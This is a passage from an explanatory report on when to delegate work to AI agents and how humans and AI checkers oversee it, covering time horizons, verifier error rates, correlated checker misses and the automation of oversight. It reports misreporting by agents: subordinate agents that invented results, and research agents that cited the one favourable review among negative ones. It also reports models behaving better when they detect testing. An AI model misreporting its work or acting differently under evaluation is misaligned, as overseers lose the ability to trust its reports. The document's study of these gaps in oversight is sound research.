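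Some evidence points to bias among experts. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer assistance. The six most skilled readers caught fewer of the difficult cancers with assistance, though six is a small sample. In another experiment, manipulated listing prices influenced estate agents' judgments as much as students'. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while the agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgment.

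But experts don't always defer to machines. *Humans Monitoring AI* (Parker, 2026) reports an experiment in which education experts reviewed identical grading recommendations. Some thought the recommendations came from an algorithm, others from a person. Those who believed they were supervising AI tended to intervene more when a grade seemed too harsh.

It is harder to tell whether users stop checking an agent's actions out of fatigue or because they have reasonably decided to. Claude Code used to ask permission before certain risky actions, and users approved 93% of the requests, according to the newsletter The AI Architect. In August 2026, Anthropic stopped asking by default. Users may have been clicking without reading, but most of the requests were probably harmless. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous and each took ten seconds to consider, a user would spend nearly three hours to catch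 one. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* reports that users let Claude Code run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and that this share rises with experience. Experienced users may have learned when the agent is reliable, or become complacent.

The Anthropic trial can't show whether bias or incentives matter more, because a rational person had little reason to resist a defensible suggestion. Participants in the hiring test seem to have missed the label leakage for a simpler reason. They wanted to do well, and some looked hard for problems, but most didn't know what label leakage looked like. This corresponds to a low α in the model.

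### What helps people check

Researchers have tested few remedies directly. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents present the best case for each option, or ask for the user's view before giving their own. The second idea has some indirect support. *When the Scaffold Stays On* cites a study in which physicians thought more critically when a system contradicted their assessment than when it agreed, and people can notice a contradiction only if they already have a view. But 60% of the analysts who had taken a side still switched when the agent disagreed, so forming a view first may not be enough. KIberblick recommends writing that view down before prompting the agent, which would at least leave a record of any change.

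There is better evidence that knowing the subject helps. The only two people in the think-aloud study who recognised or deliberately avoided label leakage were expert data scientists. Anthropic's research on how people use Claude Code also found that experts in a field succeed more often and recover more easily from errors. Both findings compare different people, so they don't show how much training would help. In the model, turning the poor checker into the good one raises the employer's utility from 4.9 to 8.6.

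Paying for good results works badly in the same example. The employer would have to add about 6 points to the worker's reward for each success before the poor checker went back to doing the task by hand, and that bonus would leave the employer with a utility of only 2.4. Paying about 0.6 points for a full-effort check would raise the employer's utility slightly, from 4.9 to 5.1. Real employers would find it hard to pay for effort, though, because they can see how long someone had a file open but not how carefully they read it.

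A separate reviewer may be more willing to find fault than the person who delegated the work. At firms that adopted coding agents, reviewers commented more and sent more code back. Working in small steps may also help. The participants who divided up the hiring test had the most valid results, though they also finished the least.

The climate researchers found that checking the AI's work was easiest when they had decided in advance what would count as a right answer. For the initial screening, they had clear rules for which papers to include, so a person could judge any of the AI's decisions. Later they asked the AI to find papers on feedback, in which waste heat from cities leads to more waste heat. It found many that seemed relevant, but the researchers had no clear criteria for which ones belonged in the review.

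## Which tasks are worth handing to an agent?

Delegating to an agent saves time on mid-sized tasks. Correcting a typo on a web page takes less time than asking an agent to do it, and an agent asked to rebuild the whole site may work for hours and still return something the owner has to redo. The shortest task worth delegating depends mainly on how long the request takes to write, and the longest largely on how fast agents become unreliable as tasks grow.

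### How success falls with task length

Patwardhan and colleagues found that models won most often on GDPval tasks that take an expert less than two hours, and that win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. Only about a quarter of the 220 tasks take under 2.4 hours, and the longest takes 100 hours, so the overall win rate understates how often models win on short tasks.

METR measures the same decline, mostly in software work. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, counted in the time a human expert needs, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR runs a model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results, which has this form:

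w = 1 / (1 + (H/h)^β)

Here h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. When H equals h, w is one half.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. GPT-5 reached about 2 hours 17 minutes. In May 2026, when METR added its result for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it also added a warning that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. The strongest models of late 2026 probably have horizons longer than that on these tasks, but nobody can say how much longer. Only 31 of the 228 tasks that METR (2026) uses take eight hours or more. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues,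 2026), adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

Estimates below 16 hours are uncertain too. METR (2026) found that fitting other reasonable curves lowers recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a consistent error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time is better established than the horizons themselves, since it changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis.

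METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The people it times are new to the work, so a two-hour task in the test might take an experienced maintainer much less time. Agents have done worse on real work. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October 2026, OpenAI's agents finished without human intervention 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In March the figures were 23% and 13%. Some of the increase may come from researchers making better choices about what to delegate. The success rates are also estimates. In OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and the company left out tasks with uncertain outcomes.

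Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80% reliability, horizons extrapolated from METR's test are 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI. The extrapolation may account for part of that gap, but other evidence also suggests that models are less capable at real work than the test implies. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

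### A worked example

To see how these costs set a range, take some illustrative numbers. A request takes 10 minutes to write, and checking takes 27% of the doing time, as on GDPval. The agent's success rate starts near 100% for very short tasks and halves with every eight hours of task length, so that w = 2^(−H/8). Waiting costs nothing, and the expert redoes failed work from scratch. Delegation then pays when

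H × 2^(−H/8) > S + 0.27H

This holds for tasks between about 14 minutes and 14.6 hours.

| Time by hand | Success rate | Expected time with the agent | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99% | 13 minutes | −3 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 96% | 19 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 2 hours | 84% | 1 hour 1 minute | 59 minutes |
| 6 hours | 59% | 4 hours 13 minutes | 1 hour 47 minutes |
| 12 hours | 35% | 11 hours 10 minutes | 50 minutes |
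| 16 hours | 25% | 16 hours 29 minutes | −29 minutes |

Handing a task to an agent saves the most minutes when the task would take a person about six hours. It saves the largest share of the time needed, about half, on tasks that would take a person around an hour and a half.

Two approximations show what sets the limits. If checking takes a share r of the doing time, the shortest worthwhile task is about S / (1 − r), or 13.7 minutes here. If success halves every D hours, the longest is about D × log₂(1/r), or 15.1 hours. A better model therefore does almost nothing for short tasks, and a quicker request almost nothing for long ones:

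| Change | Shortest task | Longest task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 minutes | 14.6 hours |
| Success halves every 16 hours | 14 minutes | 29.7 hours |
| Requests take 5 minutes | 7 minutes | 14.9 hours |
| Checking takes 13.5% of doing time | 12 minutes | 22.5 hours |
| All three | 6 minutes | 45.9 hours |

The upper limit assumes that every request takes equally long to write and that failed attempts are useless, and both assumptions are doubtful. A 14-hour task would probably need a longer request than a 14-minute one, and if the request took another three minutes for every hour of work, the limit would fall to 12.7 hours. If failed attempts leave usable drafts, the limit rises, and it disappears if repairing a failed attempt takes less than about 73% of the time the task would take without the agent.

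### Where the halving rule comes from

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed this pattern in 2025, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, as a simple way to describe METR's results. If an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every hour of a task, its chance of finishing falls exponentially as the task gets longer. A chance that halves every eight hours implies a risk of about 8.3% per hour.

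Real agents behave less evenly than this. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that difficulty for AI hardly increases as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes, then rises steadily. The shape of the curve matters most for the longest tasks. A logistic curve with the same eight-hour horizon and β = 1 gives almost the same lower limit but raises the upper limit from 14.6 to 20.8 hours.

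OpenAI's figures suggest a narrower range. The two October success rates, placed at three and six hours, fit a curve that also halves about every eight hours but starts at 60% instead of 100%. Under the same assumptions about requests and checks, delegation would be worthwhile for tasks between about 33 minutes and 8 hours. In March, both rates were below the 27% needed to make up for checking alone. The calculation is rough because a curve of this type can fit any two points, and because it treats a task that needed one hint from a person as a complete failure.

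The kind of task can matter as much as its length. OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). On METR's tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, someone who delegated everything would get a 50% success rate, while someone who had learned to recognise the tasks it always failed, and delegated only the others, would get 75% on those.

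### Running several agents at once

A person who can do other work while an agent runs has no reason to stop at one agent. The limit is then the person's own time:

tasks per day = working time / (S + R + repairs)

In the worked example, a two-hour task takes 10 minutes to specify, 32 to check and an average of 19 to redo after failures. That totals 61 minutes, so a person can finish nearly eight tasks in an eight-hour day, compared with four by hand. If each agent runs for an hour, two agents are enough to keep the person busy, and a third only adds unchecked work. If each runs for four hours, the person needs about five to stay busy.

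Switching between tasks reduces the gain. Suppose the person loses five minutes when they stop other work to check a result, and another five when they return to it. Each two-hour task then takes 71 minutes, and the daily total falls from 7.8 to 6.7. The reduction is greater for short tasks because the extra ten minutes, like time spent writing a longer request, are the same however short the task is. The shortest task worth handing over rises from 14 minutes to 29. These losses are also hard to measure, as METR found when participants in its second trial worked on several things at once.

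OpenAI's researchers already run more agents than they can closely supervise. In October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, The Rundown AI reports, and more than two thirds of researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents. Even a researcher who spent an entire eight-hour day checking agents' work would have only about ten minutes for each hour that an agent ran. At GDPval's ratio, checking work that would take a person an hour takes 16 minutes, and agents usually work several times faster than people when they succeed. Much of the output must therefore get a lighter check or none. This may be reasonable when an agent is watching a training run and produces little to read.

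A manager's span of control is the number of workers they can supervise effectively. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) apply this idea to AI delegation. They argue that the span should be smaller for critical tasks, where an overseer has to be more accurate, and can be larger for routine ones.

### When computing costs more than wages

Running many agents can also cost more than the person supervising them. The median OpenAI researcher used agents worth more than $600 a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Some used up to $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). METR paid participants in its first trial $150 an hour, or $1,200 for an eight-hour day. The comparison is loose because list prices probably overstate what OpenAI pays to run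 its own models, and its researchers presumably earn more than METR's participants did.

An agent is worth running on a single task if it costs less than the value of the time it saves. Handing over the two-hour task in the example saves 59 minutes, which is worth $146 at $150 an hour but $29 at $30 an hour. An agent that costs $50 to run would save money in the first case and lose it in the second. GPT-5's runs on GDPval cost less than a dollar each, so the cost of running an agent hardly mattered in 2025.

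In AI research, the cost of running the agent can also be a small part of the total. METR (2026) proposes comparing people and agents by all the money they spend, including on computing for their experiments. By that measure, an agent that writes code cheaply but starts many useless experiments could cost more than a person who thinks longer before running one.

### Splitting a long task

Handing over a 16-hour task whole loses time in the worked example. Splitting it into parts makes it worthwhile, even if joining each pair of neighbouring parts takes 15 minutes:

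| Number of parts | Success rate for each | Expected time before joining | Expected time with joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 16 hours 29 minutes | 16 hours 29 minutes |
| 2 | 50% | 12 hours 39 minutes | 12 hours 54 minutes |
| 4 | 71% | 9 hours 40 minutes | 10 hours 25 minutes |
| 8 | 84% | 8 hours 12 minutes | 9 hours 57 minutes |
| 16 | 92% | 8 hours 19 minutes | 12 hours 4 minutes |
| 32 | 96% | 10 hours 20 minutes | 18 hours 5 minutes |

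Splitting a job doesn't make the agent more likely to get all of it right on the first attempt. If each of eight parts has an 84% chance of success, the chance that all eight succeed is 25%, the same as for the undivided task. Splitting saves time because the person finds a failure after two hours' worth of work and redoes only that part. With too many parts, writing the requests and joining the results takes up the time saved.

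The table leaves out deciding where to divide the task, which for an expert may be much of the job. It also assumes that each check catches a fault before the next part builds on it. OpenAI released a set of AI-written mathematics papers in October and had to withdraw three the next day because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it.

Stepping in partway through a task has some of the same benefits as splitting it. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's September report involved at least one human intervention. Microsoft's developers succeeded more often when they worked in steps.

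Some long jobs need no splitting because they are already collections of short ones. METR points out that a thousand separate one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. Debugging a complicated system is different because each fix can reveal a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

### Mistakes that are hard to undo

The worked example assumes that checks catch every failure. The agent fails 16% of two-hour tasks, so if checks miss one failure in ten, about one task in 63 has an error that goes unnoticed. Delegation still saves time unless each missed error takes more than about 63 hours to fix. For 12-hour tasks, about one in 15 has a missed error, and the limit falls to 25 hours.

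How much harm an error does depends largely on whether anyone can undo it. Tomašev and colleagues contrast drafting an email with sending one, and say that financial trades and database deletions need stricter controls. They also argue that in critical work, careful monitoring can make an agent more expensive than a human.

Often only the last step of a task is irreversible. An agent can write 500 refund emails and leave them as drafts. If a person notices a wrong amount in the tenth, they can have all 500 corrected before any customer sees one. If the agent had permission to send the emails, an error in the refund formula would mean apologizing to all 500 customers.

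Tomašev and colleagues also warn about agents that pass work on to other agents. If each agent just follows its instructions, a small misunderstanding of what the person wanted can spread through the whole chain without any agent asking for clarification.

### When saving time isn't the main concern

People sometimes have good reason to delegate a task they could finish sooner themselves. Delegating can feel like less effort, as one developer in METR's first trial said. Someone at the end of a long day might sensibly spend 40 minutes supervising an agent instead of 30 minutes concentrating on the task.

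Some work is unlikely to get done without AI. In an August 2025 Anthropic survey, 132 of the company's engineers and researchers estimated that 27% of their AI-assisted work would not have been done otherwise. Such work is worth delegating if the result justifies the time it takes to specify and check. But people who delegate work they don't know how to do may also be unable to check it, like the novices who completed a data analysis with AI but couldn't explain their own model.

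Asking an agent for help can also save colleagues time, even if it saves the researcher little. OpenAI reports that attendance fell in 2026 at office hours that several teams held to help researchers with failing experiments, and that one team stopped holding them.

The main reason not to delegate a task that an agent would do faster is that people learn from doing it. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a randomised trial in which 52 programmers, most of them junior, used an unfamiliar Python library. Those with an AI assistant were not clearly faster, and they averaged 50% on a quiz about the library afterward, compared with 67% for those without one. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things tended to score better than those who only had it write code, though the trial did not randomise how they used it.

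Experts may lose skills they already have. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterward. The study wasn't randomized, so other changes at the centres could explain some of the fall.

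A loss of skill makes checking harder. If a programmer no longer knows the code well, and checking a task takes 40% of the time needed to do it by hand instead of 27%, the longest task worth handing over in the example drops from 14.6 hours to about 10. But a loss of skill can also make AI look more useful. If a two-hour task now takes the programmer three hours by hand, while requests and checks take as long as before, the apparent saving from using the agent grows from 59 minutes to 109. This is true even though the average time with the agent rises from 61 minutes to 71, because redoing failed work also takes longer.

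## How well can AI check work?

In the worked example, halving the checking time raised the length of the longest task worth delegating from 14.6 hours to 22.5. An AI could cut checking time by replacing the human checker or by helping a person check faster. Either way, it can approve faulty work (a false acceptance) or reject good work (a false alarm).

When an AI checker approves faulty work or rejects good work, both mistakes take up human time. Suppose an agent does 100 tasks of GDPval's average length and gets 70 right. A person would take 109 minutes to check each result, or 182 hours for all 100. An AI checker that approves 10% of faulty work and rejects 10% of good work would reject 27 of the 30 faulty results and 7 of the 70 good ones. A person who checks only those 34 spends 62 hours on them, including 13 on false alarms. That person also doesn't spend the 20 hours it would take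 to redo the three faulty results the AI missed. The AI checker therefore saves 140 hours, minus any time later spent fixing the missed faults, so it saves time overall unless each of those takes more than about 47 hours to fix. If the person redoes rejected work without checking it first, each false alarm wastes nearly seven hours instead of just under two.

### AI as the only checker

For GDPval, OpenAI built an automated grader based on GPT-5. Patwardhan and colleagues found that it agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. A coin toss would score 50% on the same measure, so the grader exceeded chance by only about three quarters as much as the experts did. It agreed with experts less when it graded OpenAI's own more capable models, perhaps because models tend to favor their own output. It also couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220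 tasks, some of which needed internet access.

An agreement rate doesn't show how often a checker approves failed work and how often it rejects successful work. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) measures the two separately. Its verifiers are AI systems that look at an agent's actions and screenshots and decide whether it did what the user asked, such as buying a product online. Two existing verifiers approved between 22% and 60% of failed attempts, depending on the verifier and the set of tasks.

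The Universal Verifier, which the researchers built at Microsoft, did much better. It writes a list of criteria before it sees the attempt, because a model that writes and applies criteria in one step tends to tailor them to what the agent did. It then finds the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and looks separately for side effects, such as a warranty nobody asked for. The table applies the error rates from Microsoft's own set of 140 attempts to 100 results, of which 30 are faulty:

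| Verifier | False acceptances | False alarms | Faulty results approved | Results left for a person to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, original | 45% | 24% | 14 | 33 |
| WebVoyager with GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 3 | 58 |
| WebJudge, original | 22% | 33% | 7 | 47 |
| WebJudge with GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 2 | 68 |
| Universal Verifier with GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | Fewer than 1 | 52 |

Giving the older verifiers a stronger model made them approve fewer failures but reject more successes. The Universal Verifier would roughly halve the number of results a person has to check while approving almost no failures, but its designer had tuned it on these 140 attempts. On 106 attempts that outside annotators had labelled, it approved 8% of failures, which is probably a better guide to new tasks. All the attempts came from one small agent, and a stronger agent's failures may be harder to spot.

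AI code reviewers also rarely approve buggy code, at least on short programs. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) had six AI models review Python and Java programs, some with known bugs. The models approved about 1% of the buggy programs. They rejected 3.7% of the correct ones when asked only for a verdict, and 5.9% when also asked to explain and fix any problem.

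Even a low false-alarm rate can be a nuisance when most of the work is good. If 10 programs in 100 have bugs, a reviewer with the 5.9% false-alarm rate rejects nearly all 10, along with about five correct ones. If only one in 100 has a bug, about six of every seven rejections are false alarms. A developer who accepts the suggested fixes without checking them can also end up with worse code. When the models proposed fixes for correct programs, 29% of the fixes failed the tests or didn't run.

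### Two research papers that AI couldn't rescue

Research is harder to check than a short program. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two AI papers that had been submitted to a conference but not yet made public. One was about how far people can control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data unlike what it has seen before. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and extra computing for experiments. The two papers' authors then graded the results as if they were conference submissions.

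The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, debugged rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The researchers stepped in only to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline by a day and ask for more readable writing. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible hypotheses, much like the authors' own first ideas, but dropped them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

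Each of the two agents could consult three outside AI reviewing tools and a separate AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper and a conference review form. In fifteen rounds, the separate reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it made many of the objections the authors later raised, including that the data was hand-picked. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Neither reconsidered its premises or started over, though both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

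Part of the problem was that the AI reviews listed the fatal objections alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave both kinds similar weight. The reviews also disagreed. One outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its recommendation in their final reports while the other reviews remained negative. A person judging the research would have had to decide which review to believe, which requires much of the expertise an AI reviewer is supposed to replace.

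Because both papers were bad, the experiment couldn't test how often the AI reviewers wrongly reject good ones. A reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. The self-review was also too lenient, mostly giving a "weak reject" to work that the authors rejected outright. AI did better at checking facts. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a subordinate agent invented or misreported a result, and the main agent, which had instructions to double-check, caught all five.

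When the researchers reran one question with GPT-5.6 Sol, it failed in much the same way, so the choice of model probably doesn't explain the result. But two questions are a small sample, and the graders, who had answered the same questions themselves, knew that AI had written the papers. The researchers also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model at the time. They could study only two papers partly because each took experts days to grade, so a reliable AI reviewer would save a lot of time.

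### AI as an assistant to the checker

An AI that can't replace a human checker might still help one, but early results were discouraging. In 2024, CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to criticise code, outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) found no conclusive time saving at a company that had introduced an AI reviewer, because developers had to deal with its comments and still needed human reviews.

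One remedy is to give people only the cases that the AI is unsure about. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested this by having an AI fact-checker and people judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. The AI, which searched the web, was right 87.7% of the time, and individual people were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of several people was right 71.3%.

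Sending people only those 280 sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When people could also see the web pages and quotations that the AI had found, accuracy rose to 91.3%. People had 85% fewer sentences to check, and the combined result was more accurate than people or AI alone. This may slightly overstate the gain, because the researchers chose the confidence cutoff using the same sentences.

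Showing raters more of the AI's work didn't help. When they saw its reasoning and verdict as well as its search results and quotations, they were more accurate on sentences the AI had judged correctly and less accurate on those it had misjudged, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. When they saw only the search results and quotations, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right and didn't fall where it was wrong. But this benefit disappeared once the raters had more practice, and showing them everything, including the AI's confidence, then made them less accurate than working alone.

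In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 507 people judged unfamiliar scientific and technological claims. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When people instead talked to a single AI that argued for one answer, right or wrong, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar pattern for COVID-19 claims, with accuracy rising from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and falling from 61.4% to 60.0% after one-sided advice.

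Even with these gains, many errors remain. The experiments by Carro and colleagues offered only two answers to choose from, so guessing would have scored 50%, not far below 57.6%. Debate didn't help the raters at Google DeepMind, who did better with plain evidence. It also isn't a dependable way to remove people from the process, because the results for weaker AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

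Most of these experiments measured accuracy, not time. The evidence on time comes mainly from small studies of how to present an agent's work. In *HANSEL* (2026), 14 people checked the answers of agents that browse the web. They finished faster and felt they worked less hard when they could open live versions of the relevant pages, with the agent's filters still applied, than when the agent's work was presented in existing ways. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that 12 people spotted errors faster with a redesigned record of the agent's steps. With the existing design, people had found checking slow and had still missed small errors with large effects.

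AI help that speeds up decisions can also make them less accurate. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) compared two kinds of AI help for people who report illegal content online. People decided faster with a conventional assistant that explained its answer, at least when the answer was right. When the AI was wrong, they made fewer mistakes with evaluative AI, which sets out evidence on the options instead of recommending one. Answers that were nearly right misled people most.

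### Building and testing the checker

An AI checker also needs a specification. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a table through Resy, and the agent books the right table through OpenTable. Whether that counts as success depends on what the user cares about. Rosset and colleagues decided that most users would accept it, but someone collecting Resy points might not.

Writing such decisions down takes time. The expert who designed the Universal Verifier ran 32 experiments over three weeks and wrote about 2,000 lines of instructions, on top of 3,000 lines of code. If that took 120 hours, and the verifier spares a person 48 of every 100 ten-minute checks, it takes about 1,500 attempts to save as much time as the expert spent building it. This doesn't count the time people spent labelling examples to test it. As with a reusable request, the time is easiest to recover when agents do the same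 kind of task thousands of times.

AI can do some of this work too. Rosset and colleagues asked an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 to write the verifier's instructions from scratch. They estimate that it reached about 70% of the expert's quality in about a day, or 5% of the expert's time. (Judging by their scores for agreement with human labels, about 0.55 for the agent and 0.7 for the expert, the figure may be closer to 80%.) But the agent was given the code, the design principles the expert had worked out, and human labels to measure its progress, so the 5% leaves out much of the human effort behind the result. The agent made cautious changes and missed the large ones that had helped most, but when it started from the expert's finished version, it improved the instructions further.

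The human labels used to test a checker may themselves be wrong. When outside annotators saw the Universal Verifier's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always because it pointed out a failure they had missed. Some may have deferred to it, as the analysts in Anthropic's trial did to their agent. Farrag found a more basic fault in the version of a widely used set of programming problems released with an earlier study of AI reviewers. The file contained tests but never ran them, so any program that loaded would pass. Many other programs labelled correct had real defects. With the original labels, the reviewers' false-alarm rates appeared to be 10.6% and 16.0%, about three times the rates after Farrag corrected the labels.

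### When the checker makes the same mistake

A checker adds little if it misses the same errors as whatever produced the work. If an agent took the request for the band's stage plot literally and drew the drums in front of the singers, an AI checker that compared the drawing with the request would approve it.

Suppose an agent gets 30 of 100 tasks wrong, and a checker misses 10% of other systems' mistakes. At that rate, the checker would approve three of the 30 faulty results. But if ten of the 30 come from a misunderstanding that the checker shares, it will approve all ten and about two of the rest, or about 12 in total. Testing the checker only on other systems' mistakes wouldn't reveal the shared misunderstanding.

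The same thing weakens a second check. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out the calculation for two checkers that look at the same work. If they miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the faults, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The share of faults that two checkers both miss is the share they would both miss if their errors were unrelated, plus any extra overlap. Suppose there are 1,000 faulty results, and the first checker misses 5% of them while the second misses 10%. The first checker alone would let 50 through.

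| Correlation between misses | Faults that both miss | Faults that only the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 45 |
| 0.26 | 22 | 28 |
| 0.36 | 29 | 21 |
| 0.69, the highest possible here | 50 | 0 |

Gorbett and colleagues measured the correlations used in the middle two rows with simple classifiers that read models' internal activity while the models judged whether statements were true. The correlation averaged 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. With either figure, more than four times as many faults get past both checkers as in the first row.

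Choosing a checker from a different family is therefore less useful than it sounds. In the example, it reduces the faults that both checkers miss from 29 to 22, but halving the second checker's error rate within the same family reduces them to about 20. The benefit was smaller in the real data. Both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false statements when the models came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another way of reading the models, pairs from different families did slightly worse. Gorbett and colleagues conclude that accuracy matters more than family.

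Other studies differ on how much AI checkers' errors overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap between models from the same developer and between more accurate models, which suggests progress alone may not make checkers more independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of AI judge, though disagreement among the human raters could explain some of those. But in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), the errors of three leading models overlapped by only 16% to 21%. Some models accepted partial evidence as complete, while others added requirements that nobody had set. An overlap of that size can still mean correlated errors, because if two checkers each got 15% of cases wrong independently, both would be wrong on only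 about 8% of the cases that either got wrong.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested this more directly by planting 150 errors in 30 pieces of Claude's work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts). Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. The mixed pair didn't clearly beat two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using two different models. Even the mixed pair missed 43% of the errors, though Song matched findings to errors partly by keywords, which may have left some correct findings uncounted.

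## How fast can oversight work be automated?

Besides checking finished work, people who oversee AI systems decide what to test, build the tests, find out what went wrong after an incident and look for ways to make models behave better. AI can speed up each of these jobs, but it also adds to them, because the same tools help everyone else produce more work that needs overseeing.

### What oversight work consists of

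The parts of oversight work differ in how hard they are to specify and check. This table runs roughly from the easiest to hand to an AI to the hardest:

| Work | What someone has to specify | How someone can check the result |
|---|---|---|
| Reading records of agents' actions | One set of criteria, reusable for many records | Quick if the AI points to a bad step, slow if it reports that nothing is wrong |
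| Reviewing AI-written code | Little for ordinary bugs, more for a project's unwritten rules | Run the tests, then have someone who knows the code read it |
| Building and running evaluations | Little to repeat a test, a lot to decide what a new one should measure | Easy to recalculate a score, hard to show that it predicts behavior in real use |
| Investigating incidents | Hard to say at the start, because nobody yet knows what happened | Logs can confirm what an agent did, but not why |
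| Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend | Little if there is a score to improve, a lot if there isn't | Easy if the score measures the right thing, otherwise a matter of judgement |

Even within a single job, some work is easier to automate than the rest. METR had to add longer tasks to its time-horizon test, and by early 2026 even those were nearly too easy for the best models, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). A computer can run such a test overnight, but someone has to devise tasks that would take a skilled person a week and that a program can score fairly.

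METR also wants to test how models are likely to behave, which is harder. Models typically detect when they are being tested and behave better when they do. METR was considering very realistic simulations but didn't know whether they would be feasible.

Incidents are harder to plan for. METR has investigated how agents behaved, reasoned and worked together in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. An AI can search the logs of such an incident much faster than a person, but an investigator often learns what to search for only by following up on something odd.

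### How the human share limits the speedup

Suppose people still have to do a share v of the hours, and AI makes the rest a times faster. The whole job then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (v + (1 − v)/a)

If AI did every oversight task and a person checked the results at GDPval's ratio of checking time to doing time, v would be 0.27. With a at 10, a job that used to take 100 hours would need 27 hours of human work and 7.3 hours for everything else, or 34.3 hours in total. That is a speedup of about 2.9x, and an infinitely fast AI would raise it only to 3.7x.

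Suppose AI output grows tenfold. The same staff, working 2.9 times as fast, could cover about 29% of it at the old standard. To cover all of it, they would have to spend less than a third as long on each item, or their employer would need 3.4 times as many staff.

| Human share (v) | Speedup, a = 10 | Speedup, a = 100 | Tenfold output covered, a = 10 | Tenfold output covered, a = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
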